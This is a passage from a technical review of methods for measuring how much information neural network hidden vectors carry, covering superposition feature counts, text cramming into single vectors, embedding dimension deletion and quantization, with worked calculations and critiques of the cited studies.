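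*Superposition as Lossy Compression* gives two conflicting figures for the number of effective features in that feed-forward block. In the main text, about 21,000 dictionary features activate there, and the entropy formula reduces them to 5,600 effective features, or 11 per dimension. The caption of the plot comparing the layers gives a peak of 10,000 for the same block, or 20 per dimension, and the text also mentions a twentyfold compression. Bereska and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures. Both are far above 1 per dimension, but they differ by almost a factor of two, which is as large as many of the differences someone might want to measure.

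### What the exponential of the entropy counts

Bereska and colleagues describe $F$ as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, and cite Shannon's source coding theorem, but the theorem doesn't support this. It concerns the average number of bits per symbol when a source emits one symbol at a time, as in the earlier example with the letters A to D. For shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, that average is 1.5 bits, and $2^{1.5}$ is again 2.83. The theorem isn't about neurons, and a hidden vector can contain several features at once.

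The claim fails in simple cases, where $F$ can be lower or higher than the number of neurons needed. If three features can take any values in any combination, encoding them on separate directions takes three neurons, however unequal their activations are. But if their shares are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, $F$ is only 1.12. Four equally active features that never occur together have an $F$ of 4, but two neurons can store them in opposite pairs, and a ReLU recovers each one exactly.

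$F$ does not measure bits either. If 1,000 independent on/off features are each active half the time, the pattern of active features has an entropy of 1,000 bits. If each is active 1% of the time, the entropy is 81 bits, but $F$ is 1,000 in both cases because the shares are equal. A network can therefore have many more features than dimensions while its vectors hold less than one bit per dimension.

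In discussing limitations, Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ more modestly, as the effective size of the alphabet that a layer uses, and say it is best suited to comparing networks under identical conditions. The mathematics does support this reading.

### How the dictionary changes the count

The square pet vector has one direction for the animal and one for the setting, so it should count as two features in two dimensions. But activations in a sparse autoencoder cannot be negative. One dictionary that rebuilds the vector exactly has separate features for cat, dog, indoors and outdoors, each active half the time, so $F$ is 4 and $\psi$ is 2. Another has one feature for each combination, such as "indoor cat". It rebuilds the vector just as well with 29% less total activation, so its penalty is lower. $F$ is still 4, but this dictionary has no feature for cats in general.

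Splitting changes the count in a similar way. If the autoencoder splits the largest feature in the example with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 into two equal halves, $F$ rises from 2.83 to 4, although the network hasn't changed. The survey by Shi and colleagues covers several more ways for a dictionary to go wrong:

- In absorption, a general feature goes silent on some inputs because a narrower one takes over. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", which had a feature of its own.
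- A dictionary that is too small merges features that often occur together.
- In one test on artificial data, autoencoders explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true directions. With a different data generator and matching rule, recovery was almost complete.

Dictionaries trained with different random seeds sometimes learn mostly the same features. In one comparison of two dictionaries for the same model, each with 3,072 features, 94% of the features in the first had a close match in the second. The matching features could still be wrong, because both dictionaries may share the same bias.

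*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) suggests a more principled way to choose a dictionary. It considers the smallest dictionary and the fewest active features that can describe every vector exactly. If the network uses a rich enough set of feature combinations, any dictionary with even one feature fewer must sometimes use twice as many features for a single input. The true number of features would then be the dictionary size below which the number of active features suddenly jumps. However, the theorem assumes exact reconstruction, and autoencoders on real networks leave errors.

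### Features and the task

Like rank, $F$ takes no account of the task, and even a perfect dictionary would not change that. Measured changes in $F$ also don't consistently correspond to better or worse networks. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered both $F$ and accuracy. Training image classifiers to resist deliberately misleading inputs raised $F$ by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks.

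Removing features shows whether a task needs them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from the hidden vectors of Pythia-70M. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. Marks and colleagues found 67 dictionary features that affected the classifier, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy on the group with the worst results from 24.4% to 76.0%, while removing 55 random features left it at 24.4%. Counting only the features a task needs would be much closer to measuring efficiency, but it requires a new experiment for every task.

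### Dictionaries for the largest models

Researchers have trained dictionaries with 16 million features on GPT-4 and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose these sizes before training, so the sizes alone show only how many features they allowed. *Representational Capacity* (2026) nevertheless takes the Claude 3 Sonnet features as evidence of superposition, because they far outnumber the model's dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), the team that trained the Claude dictionaries expected the model's full set of features to be orders of magnitude larger still.

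Bereska and colleagues leave models with billions of parameters to future work, so there is no large-model value of $F$ to compare with the one for Pythia-70M. A fair comparison would also need a rule for how the dictionary should grow with the model, because a larger dictionary can raise $F$ by itself.

### Superposition and the fall of loss with width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) study larger models without autoencoders. They start from a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and use a term in the optimizer to control how many the model represents.

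With weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features, and its loss comes from the ones it leaves out. If the frequency of the $i$-th feature falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls roughly as the width to the power of $-(\alpha-1)$. If $\alpha$ is 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

With strong superposition, the model represents every feature and the loss comes from interference. The average squared overlap between $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions cannot be lower than

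$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)},$$

which is close to $1/m$ when there are many more directions than dimensions. For 50,000 directions, it is 0.00096 at a width of 1,024 and 0.00022 at 4,096. Because the error depends on squared overlaps, doubling the width roughly halves the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies, though the loss fell faster when the frequencies were very unequal.

To test this on language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. They used four open model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted

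$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size. The fitted exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part that does. From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. The average squared overlap between rows of the output matrix also fell roughly as $1/m$.

The overlap result is weak evidence, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. The exponent is more interesting, but wider models in these families are also deeper and have more parameters. Liu and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the loss due to limited depth happens to fall at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support a link between width and loss but don't establish interference as the cause. A better test would be to train models that differ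 only in width and measure interference and loss in each.

The toy model also does not reach strong superposition at every width under ordinary training. To achieve this, Liu and colleagues added an optimizer term that pushes every feature's direction towards length 1. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that narrow toy models omit some features even when all features are equally common, and that only wider ones represent them all. The loss may therefore follow different rules below and above a certain width.

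Even if interference explains the trend up to 70 billion parameters, it may explain less beyond that. Liu and colleagues note that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth. Kimi K3's vectors, for example, are narrower than those of the far smaller Llama 3.2 90B (7,168 numbers against 8,192), so any advantage Kimi K3 has in predicting text must come from something other than a wider vector.

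## How much text one vector can carry

Counting directions or features shows how a vector is laid out, but not how much a model can read from it. Cramming measures this directly, by storing a text in one vector and checking whether the model can reproduce it. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, used this procedure:

1. Take a trained language model and freeze its weights.
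2. Put a vector of random numbers in front of a text, in the place where the model normally receives the vector for a token.
3. Run the model and measure the cross-entropy of its prediction for each token, given the vector and the correct preceding tokens.
4. Change the numbers in the vector by gradient descent to lower the cross-entropy, for up to 5,000 steps.
5. Repeat with longer texts until the model's top guess is right for fewer than 99% of the tokens.

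Each text gets its own vector. For the larger models and longer texts, finding one took 10 to 20 minutes on an A100 chip.

### The ceiling and the two gains

A vector of width $d$ with $b$ bits per number has at most $2^{db}$ different states. A vocabulary of size $|V|$ allows $|V|^L$ different texts of $L$ tokens. If every such text needs its own state, $|V|^L$ cannot exceed $2^{db}$, so

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}.$$

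Llama-3.1-8B has hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At 16 bits per number, each vector takes up 65,536 bits. A token needs up to 16.97 bits, so the ceiling is 3,862 tokens per vector.

A language model can guess many tokens without any help, so the length of the reproduced text overstates what the vector contributes. Kuratov and colleagues therefore subtract the model's unaided performance in two ways. Token gain is the number of additional tokens the model gets right with the vector. Information gain is the drop in the text's total cross-entropy:

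$$C_H = H_{\text{without vector}} - H_{\text{with vector}}.$$

Suppose a text has ten tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 1/8, so encoding the text takes 30 bits. For four of the tokens, 1/8 is the highest probability the model assigns to any candidate, so it already predicts them correctly. A vector that raises the probability of all ten tokens to 1 has a token gain of 6 and an information gain of 30 bits.

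The table shows results for passages from old books. The last column, capacity utilisation, is token gain divided by the ceiling. Mamba, which has no attention, can also reproduce text from one vector.

| Model | Width | Longest text (tokens) | Token gain | Capacity utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 71 | 9.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 96 | 81 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 158 | 7.5% |
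| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 128 | 150 | 5.7% |
| Mamba-130M | 768 | 32 | 66 | 8.3% |
| Mamba-370M | 1,024 | 128 | 113 | 10.8% |
| Mamba-790M | 1,536 | 256 | 204 | 13.0% |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 349 | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 426 | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 720 | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 1,094 | 28.3% |

The models may have seen these books in training, so Kuratov and colleagues repeated the test on fan fiction published after October 2024. The results were almost the same, so the models were probably not reproducing memorised books.

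They also tested random sequences of words. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce only 792 tokens of these, about half as many as for books, but its information gain was 4,541, close to the 4,866 for books. A random word is harder to predict than a word in a sentence, so each one uses more of the vector's capacity. Each model reproduced a text perfectly if the text's total cross-entropy was below a threshold specific to that model. Above the threshold, the vector lowered the cross-entropy by a roughly constant amount. The Pythia models fit this pattern less well, with information gains 26% to 46% higher for random words than for books.

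Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors; it would have reproduced 8,192 if each vector had added as much as the first. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, which together filled its 2,048-token context.

### 28% or 7%

For Llama-3.1-8B, the token gain of 1,094 is 28% of the 3,862-token ceiling. The information gain of 4,866, read as bits, is 7.4% of the vector's 65,536 bits, or 1.2 bits for each number in the vector.

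The two percentages differ because the ceiling assumes 16.97 bits per token, while the information gain averages only 4.45 bits per additional correct token. The ratio of these two figures is 3.8, the same as the ratio between the percentages. The ceiling applies to sequences in which every token is equally likely. If a model encodes English text at 3 bits per token, 65,536 bits could hold more than 21,000 tokens, so 28% greatly overstates how full the vector is.

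Kuratov and colleagues also note that the vector takes up more bits than the text itself. Cramming therefore saves positions in the model's context but doesn't save storage. Stored as ordinary characters, the 1,568 tokens take about 80% as many bits as the vector. Arithmetic coding with Pythia-160M's probabilities shrinks book text by a further factor of 6.8, so the vector is more than eight times as large as the compressed text.

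### Bits or nats

Kuratov and colleagues report information gain in bits, but their random-word results suggest the figures are in nats. They drew the words from a list of 100,000. If all words were equally likely, each one holds 16.6 bits, and a model that doesn't know the list needs more than that on average. If Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 4,541 is in bits, it covers at most about 273 words. The token gain was 623, so the vector would have supplied at least 2.3 tokens per word, besides any word endings the model could already guess. That is a lot, because the model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens includes many whole English words. If the gain is in nats, it equals 6,552 bits and covers up to 394 words, and the minimum falls to a more plausible 1.6 tokens per word.

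The results for books also suggest that the gain of 4,866 is in nats, not bits. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, explicitly uses base-2 logarithms, and its results for Llama-3.1-8B work out at about 3.05 bits per token of book text. At that rate, a gain of 4,866 bits would cover about 1,590 tokens, and a token gain of 1,094 would mean that the model predicted only 31% of them correctly unaided. A gain of 4,866 nats, or 7,020 bits, would cover about 2,300 tokens and imply that the model predicted 52% correctly unaided, which is close to the typical rate of around half for a model with this cross-entropy.

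The figure of 1,590 tokens is close to the longest text that Llama-3.1-8B reproduced, which favours bits. But the reported gains must include longer texts, because Pythia-2.8B's token gain of 150 exceeds its longest reproduced text of 128 tokens. Nats are therefore more likely, though neither check is conclusive. If Llama-3.1-8B's information gain is in nats, it equals 10.7% of the vector's bits, or 1.7 bits per number.

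### Trends with model size

Kuratov and colleagues describe the 3B and 8B Llama models as having the same theoretical capacity, and conclude that the 8B model's higher utilisation comes from its larger number of parameters. They list both models with a width of 4,096, but the 3B model's width is 3,072, as *When Less is More* reports. Correcting this lowers the 3B model's theoretical capacity to 2,897 tokens and raises its utilisation on books from 18.7% to 24.9%, compared with 28.3% for the 8B model. On random words, the corrected utilisation is 15.8% for the 3B model, compared with 16.1% for the 8B model, which leaves almost no difference to attribute to the number of parameters.

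With the correct widths, information gain per number on random words is 1.11 for the 1B model, 1.10 for the 3B model and 1.11 for the 8B model, in the published units. Within this family, the capacity of one vector grew in proportion to its width. There are only three models, and results vary enough between texts that such close agreement is partly luck. Still, few of the measures covered so far have been this steady across an eightfold range of model sizes.

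Between the smallest and largest models, utilisation fell from 9.0% to 5.7% in Pythia and rose from 8.3% to 16.6% in Mamba. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia models are undertrained, and that utilisation could indicate whether a model needs more training.

The Pythia trend may instead come from the optimiser settings, because Kuratov and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for every model. When Tarasov and colleagues tried several rates on Pythia-1.4B, the vector held 188 tokens at 0.01 and 544 at 0.5. At 0.5, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models reached 11, 102 and 544 tokens, so utilisation rose with size. This trend isn't reliable either, because that rate was probably too high for the smallest model, which reached 80 tokens in the original study. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each model.

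### Exact reconstruction

A model can meet the 99% threshold and still reproduce the text badly in ordinary use. The test uses teacher forcing, which means the model receives the correct preceding tokens at every step, even after a wrong guess. Ordinarily, the model continues from its own output, so one early mistake can make the rest of the text wrong.

Tarasov and colleagues found that the errors clustered at the first two tokens. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, vectors that scored 99.1% under teacher forcing reproduced only 0.4% of the text when the model generated it alone by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Even vectors that averaged 99.96% under teacher forcing reproduced only 40% of the text on average.

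An alternative, progressive cramming, starts with the first token and optimises the vector until the model gets it right. It then adds tokens one at a time, continuing each time from the current vector. It stops when a new token takes more than 1,000 steps or the whole text takes more than 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,438 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 380 across 50 passages. The information gain was 4,391 bits, or 1.07 bits per number in the vector, which is 6.7% of the vector's storage at 16 bits per number.

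A text that is reproduced exactly under teacher forcing may still contain errors when the model generates it one token at a time. The main results of *Progressive Cramming* list 100% accuracy for greedy decoding, but an appendix reports only 68% to 70% for Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-1.4B with an ordinary decoder. The optimiser stops as soon as the correct token scores slightly higher than the next best one. Generating one token at a time adds up the same numbers in a different order from processing the whole text at once, and the rounding differences can reverse such a narrow lead. Tarasov and colleagues recovered most of the lost tokens by making the decoder calculate the same way as in training. Requiring a clear lead raised Llama-3.1-8B's greedy accuracy to 97% but lowered its capacity to 1,251 tokens.

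These measured capacities also depend on the optimiser. Tarasov and colleagues tried confining each vector to a 256-dimensional slice of the full space, with the slice learned separately for each text. Measured capacity rose from 1,438 to 1,697 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and from 335 to 957 for SmolLM2-1.7B. The ordinary method could have reached every vector in these slices, so the restriction must have helped by making good vectors easier to find. The reported numbers are therefore lower limits, and for SmolLM2-1.7B the ordinary method was far below the true maximum.

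In four models, the optimiser tended to need more steps to add less predictable tokens (rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.59), which supports the view that the vector stores what the model cannot predict. Giving SmolLM2-1.7B up to 1,024 preceding tokens from the same book hardly changed how much of the continuation the vector could hold.

### Damage to other abilities

A crammed vector can reproduce a text and still make the model worse at using that text. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations. They kept the text of each question and put a vector encoding the same text in front of it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

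A harsher test used MMLU, a set of exam questions, with five solved examples before each question. When a vector replaced only the examples, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 48.1%. When it replaced the question as well, accuracy fell to zero and the model produced no readable answers. Replacing the crammed vector with a random one left accuracy at 62.7%, so an unfamiliar input alone does not explain the drop.

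The optimiser chose the vector to make the model recite the question, which helps explain the zero. The HellaSwag result is better evidence of interference, because that task only required the model to compare given endings. Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers restored HellaSwag accuracy but destroyed the reconstruction, so the same early computations seem to be responsible for both the reconstruction and the interference.

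Slides from FusionBrainLab, the laboratory behind the study, go further and suggest that a vector can store nothing the model can use, even when the text is reconstructed perfectly. But in the study itself, SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 32-token passages from a vector and then kept writing, and another language model rated 10 of the 16 continuations as relevant. This small test suggests that the model could use some of the content.

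### The frozen model as the reader

Capacity also depends on the model that reads the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers, briefly trained the shortened models to repair the damage, and repeated the test. The vector had 4,096 numbers each time.

| Layers kept | Tokens reproduced | Information gain (bits) | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 545 | 0.13 |
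| 2 | 184 | 896 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,858 | 0.45 |
| All 32 | 1,438 | 4,391 | 1.07 |

The bits per number rose eightfold, although the vector stayed the same size. As with Xu and colleagues' usable information, the amount depends on what reads the vector.

Capacity also depends on width. Tarasov and colleagues cut three SmolLM2 models down to eight layers each and found capacities of 42, 85 and 429 tokens at widths of 576, 960 and 2,048. Information gain rose from 0.44 to 0.99 bits per number in the vector, so total information gain grew faster than width. In the Llama models it grew in proportion to width, but those models kept all their layers and also differ in depth.

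Tarasov and colleagues conclude that capacity always rises with depth and model size, but their results include exceptions, and the reader's training clearly matters too. SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 455 tokens with its first eight layers but only 335 with all 24, perhaps because only the shortened version had the extra training. With four layers it reproduced 404 tokens, more than the larger Qwen3-4B (192) and Qwen3-8B (304) at the same depth.

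Information gain is also an unreliable estimate of stored information when the model predicts text poorly without the vector. When Tarasov and colleagues replaced SmolLM2-1.7B's trained layers with random ones, capacity fell from 335 to 149 tokens, but information gain rose from 1,208 to 4,396 bits. That is about 30 bits per token, although 16 bits are enough to pick any token from the model's vocabulary. Without the vector, the damaged model gave high probability to wrong tokens, so much of the gain came from correcting bad predictions.

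### Crammed vectors and a model's own vectors

Cramming shows that Llama-3.1-8B can read about 1 bit per number from a suitably chosen input vector, far more than it gets from an ordinary token's vector. An ordinary token's vector identifies one entry in the vocabulary, which takes at most 17 bits, or 0.004 bits per number.

These results don't show that the model writes such dense vectors itself, because gradient descent found each one by adjusting it thousands of times against a known text. Networks trained to compress text in one pass, like the compressors whose ranks levelled off with width, don't do this search. Kuratov and colleagues put the usual limit for lossless compression by these networks at about ten tokens per vector.

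*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* reports that language models' vectors typically hold relatively little information about the input, regardless of how much data and computation is used in training. Vectors from networks trained to regenerate their input allow nearly perfect recall. The training objective, rather than the vector's capacity, therefore seems to limit how much of the input can be recovered from a language model's vectors. Training a model to predict the next token puts little pressure on it to store a whole passage in one vector, because attention gives it access to the earlier tokens.

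How much text a network can recover from a vector also depends on the vector's position. A crammed vector enters at the bottom of the network, so every layer can help decode it, but only a few layers can decode a hidden vector near the top. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the last four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it reproduced just 330 tokens. A capacity of 1 bit per number at the input is therefore a poor estimate for vectors deeper in the network.

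It is uncertain whether a faster compressor could learn to produce crammed vectors. Many different vectors work for the same text, and Kuratov and colleagues found that points on the straight line between two of them gave errors. Tarasov and colleagues learned one 256-dimensional slice that worked for 50 passages, with an average capacity of 742 tokens. On 50 new passages, its capacity was about 9 tokens.

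A related method gave more encouraging results. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets used two learned vectors to make frozen models produce hundreds of correct tokens in a single forward pass. They found that the vectors that produce a given text form a connected, localised region, which they consider a good basis for training an encoder.

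## Removing dimensions and precision until the task fails

A task may need only part of the information in a hidden vector. The most direct way to find out how much it needs is to shrink the vector step by step and measure the task score each time.

Information theory describes this trade with two quantities. The rate is the number of bits that the shrunken vector keeps, and the distortion is the average damage from shrinking it. For a hidden vector $Z$ and a shrunken version $\hat Z$, the lowest possible distortion at rate $R$ is

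$$D(R) = \min_{I(Z;\hat Z)\,\le\,R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(Z,\hat Z)\big],$$

where $\delta$ measures the damage. It can be the squared distance between the two vectors or the task's error. Plotting distortion against rate gives a rate-distortion curve. Nobody can compute the true minimum for a large network, so researchers plot what particular methods achieve, which can only be as good as the minimum or worse.

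The square pet vector holds one bit for the animal and one for the setting. If the task is to name the animal, the error is 50% at a rate of 0 bits and zero at 1 bit, and keeping the second bit as well leaves it at zero. Allowing a 10% error lowers the required rate to $1-H_b(0.1)$, or 0.53 bits. If the task is to name both, the error reaches zero only at 2 bits, so the same vector has a different curve of error against rate for each task.

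### Dropping coordinates

Text embeddings are vectors that summarise whole texts for search engines and classifiers. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted random coordinates from the embeddings of six models and tested the shortened embeddings on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. The choice of coordinates made little difference. With half of the coordinates deleted, every model kept at least 95% of its classification score. On retrieval, five models kept at least 94%, and the sixth, Contriever, kept 87%.

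Researchers tested three explanations for why deleting half of a vector's coordinates lowers a model's score only a little: the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, many coordinates are correlated, or a few outlying coordinates account for most of the performance. None of these predicted how well a model kept its score. The researchers then deleted one coordinate at a time and found that many deletions raised the score, including 430 of the 1,024 in the model E5-large. They think the score drops so little because deleting half of the coordinates removes harmful ones along with useful ones.

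That evidence is weak, because each deletion changed E5-large's score of about 0.714 by only a few ten-thousandths. If single coordinates had no real effect, about half of the deletions would still raise the score by chance. The number of coordinates that look harmful also depends heavily on the benchmark. In MPNet, 595 of 768 looked harmful for retrieval but only 246 for classification.

Plain geometry may explain most of the result. Search engines compare embeddings by their cosine, which is a sum over all coordinates, and a random half of a long sum is a good estimate of the whole. If the coordinates contribute about equally, keeping $n$ of $N$ changes the cosine between two nearly perpendicular vectors by roughly

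$$\sqrt{\frac{1-n/N}{n}}.$$

Deleting half of a vector's 384 coordinates gives a typical change of 0.051, and deleting 90% of a vector's 4,096 coordinates gives 0.047. This fits the study's most extreme case, E5-Mistral, which has 4,096 coordinates and kept 90% of its score after losing 90% of them. A wide vector can lose a larger share of its coordinates just because it has more of them, so this share is a poor way to compare the efficiency of small and large models.

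Deleting dimensions affects language models that generate text less evenly. Takeshita and colleagues deleted either the first or the last half of the final hidden vector in two models, along with the matching half of the output matrix. The ranges cover both cases.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, full | Llama, halved | Qwen 2.5 7B, full | Qwen, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.1% | 58.0–58.6% | 71.8% | 70.9% |
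| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 51.9% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.4% | 0.9–1.4% | 76.6% | 1.1–4.5% |

Takeshita and colleagues count SQuAD v2 among the tasks that models can still do after their vectors are halved, but all four models with halved vectors score exactly 50.07%. In the test set, 5,945 of the 11,873 questions (also 50.07%) have no answer in the passage. A model that never answers would get the same score, so these scores can't show whether the halved vectors still support reading comprehension.

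The collapse on GSM8K probably comes from the length of the answers. MMLU requires one choice among four options, whereas a GSM8K solution requires many tokens. If a halved vector still gives an acceptable token 97% of the time, a 100-token solution contains no mistakes only 5% of the time.

### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls, prepares a vector for being cut. It applies the training loss $\ell$ to several shortened versions of the vector at once:

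$$\sum_{m \in M} c_m\, \ell\big(z_{1:m}\big),$$

where $z_{1:m}$ is the first $m$ coordinates and $c_m$ is a weight. With $M$ = {64, 128, 256, 512, 768}, the first 64 coordinates have to work alone as well as inside every longer version.

*To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) compares five pairs of text encoders that differ only in whether they were trained with the Matryoshka loss. The ordinary encoders nearly always did better until about 80% of the coordinates were deleted. Beyond that, the Matryoshka encoders did better, and their lead grew as more coordinates were deleted. Their first coordinates also varied more across texts, which suggests that the training moves information to the front of the vector. The gain at small sizes can be modest. In an example from SBERT's documentation page *Matryoshka Embeddings*, vectors cut to 8.3% of their size kept 98.4%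 of their performance with Matryoshka training and 96.5% without it.

The controlled comparison used small encoders. Among finished models with about 4 billion parameters, there was no visible difference between those trained with and without the Matryoshka loss, but these models also differ in many other ways.

### Trading dimensions for precision

*When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026) lowers the rate by reducing the number of coordinates and storing each remaining number in fewer bits. The rate is the number of coordinates times the bits per coordinate. To reduce the number of coordinates, the paper either keeps the first ones or projects the vectors onto the directions with the most variance. The table shows the best result for gte-Qwen2, a 7-billion-parameter embedding model, as a percentage of its original score. Its full vector has 3,584 numbers of 32 bits each.

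| Storage limit | Bits per vector | Classification | Clustering | Sentence similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,469 | 100.0 | 100.2 | 100.5 | 99.2 |
| 1% | 1,147 | 100.0 | 100.1 | 100.4 | 96.0 |
| 0.1% | 115 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 87.1 | 52.1 |
| 0.01% | 11 | 99.5 | 77.6 | 53.5 | 5.9 |

Classification still works with 8 bits per text, stored as two 4-bit numbers. This is less surprising given that a label holds at most 2.3 bits, since four of the five datasets have two classes and the fifth has five possible star ratings. A search engine has to distinguish each document from all the others, and identifying one document among a million takes 20 bits even with a perfect code.

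The method also favored the 8-bit result. Kisako and colleagues fitted the projection and the rounding levels separately to each dataset, partly on the test texts (though without their labels), and the table reports whichever setting scored best. A code for kinds of text not known in advance would probably need more bits.

The comparison between models depends on whether the horizontal axis shows the percentage of original storage kept or the number of bits. With 0.1% of its original storage, Qwen3-Embedding-8B keeps 71.6% of its retrieval score, while Nomic, a much smaller model with 768-coordinate vectors, keeps 12.0%. But 0.1% is 131 bits for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 25 bits for Nomic. With 128 bits each, they keep 71.6% and 66.0%, so most of the larger model's apparent advantage comes from its larger original vectors.

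### Useful redundancy

A vector that still works after heavy cutting may not be wasteful, because the extra numbers can protect against noise. Suppose a layer stores the animal bit in nine numbers, each +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Without noise, eight of the nine can be deleted without losing accuracy. If noise independently flips each number 10% of the time, a reader using one number is wrong 10% of the time. Taking the majority of three numbers reduces the error rate to 2.8%, and taking the majority of all nine reduces it to 0.09%.

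Such copies are often useful because they protect against noise. Dropout, which lowered the feature counts of Bereska and colleagues, adds noise during training, so a network that stores a fact in only one unit will often lose it. Storing numbers at low precision also adds noise. With many coordinates, the rounding errors partly cancel in a cosine, which helps explain why the best 1% setting for retrieval in gte-Qwen2 was 512 numbers of 2 bits each. Coordinates that look redundant when a researcher deletes them can therefore be necessary when the numbers are stored at low precision.

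### Choosing neurons by mapping entropy

Random deletion treats all coordinates alike. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, look for the neurons that are most worth keeping, without using labels. They replace each neuron's output by its sign and count how often each pattern of signs $\phi$ occurs, which gives its probability $p(\phi)$. For a chosen subset of neurons, they group the patterns that look identical on the subset and spread each group's probability evenly over its members, which gives $\bar p(\phi)$. The mapping entropy is the divergence between the two:

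$$S_{\text{map}} = \sum_\phi p(\phi)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\phi)}{\bar p(\phi)}.$$

The best subset of a given size is the one with the lowest mapping entropy.

Suppose the pet layer has one neuron for the animal and one for the setting, and 40% of the photographs show indoor cats, 40% indoor dogs, 10% outdoor cats and 10% outdoor dogs. Keeping only the animal neuron leaves two groups of 50%. Spreading each group's probability evenly over its two patterns gives every pattern 25%, so the mapping entropy is 0.28 bits. Keeping only the setting neuron leaves groups of 80% and 20%, and spreading these evenly recovers the original probabilities, so the mapping entropy is zero. The method would therefore keep the setting neuron, although a classifier of cats and dogs could then only guess. A mapping entropy of zero shows only that the patterns within each group are equally common, not that the subset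 holds all the information.

Mele and colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to tell shifted images of the digit 1 from images of the digit 7. When they kept 3 to 12 neurons, the subsets with low mapping entropy were more accurate than most random subsets of the same size. The advantage faded when they kept more neurons, since any large subset of the 30 includes most of the useful ones.

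They also trained a student network of 10 neurons to imitate a teacher with 2. When the student's neurons were exact copies of the teacher's, the method selected one copy of each. In the trained student, whose copies were slightly imperfect, it needed 4 neurons to represent both teacher neurons equally. The method treats small differences between copies as information to preserve, even when they don't matter for the output.

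This method is difficult to scale up. A layer of 30 neurons has 155 million subsets of size 15, and Aldrigo, Menichetti and Potestio (2024), in *Low-resolution descriptions of model neural activity reveal hidden features*, note that checking every subset quickly becomes infeasible as a network grows. Mele and colleagues use a random search for their larger layers, but this doesn't make up for a lack of data. As with binning, nearly every input to a layer of 4,096 neurons would have its own pattern, so all the patterns would be equally common and every subset would have a mapping entropy near zero. Mele and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

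### Fewer bits per number in language models

Companies that run language models already carry out the precision test at scale, because storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory and time. A simple 4-bit method divides the largest number in a vector by 7 to get a step size, then rounds every number to the nearest multiple of the step.

One large number in a vector can make the rounding step too coarse for the small ones. In the vector (0.3, −0.5, 0.8, 21), the step is 3, so the first three numbers round to zero. Rotating the vector before rounding avoids this. One rotation turns it into (10.8, −9.7, −11, 10.5), which reduces the step to 1.57. Rounding these numbers and rotating back gives about (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, 21.2), which at least preserves the signs of the small numbers.

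*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) shows how close this approach comes to the theoretical limit. Shannon's theory implies that with $b$ bits per number, no method can guarantee a squared error below $4^{-b}$ of a vector's squared length, so each added bit cuts this limit to a quarter. The paper's method rotates the vector randomly, then rounds each number to well-chosen levels. At 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, its errors are 0.36, 0.117, 0.03 and 0.009 of the squared length, compared with limits of 0.25, 0.063, 0.016 and 0.004.

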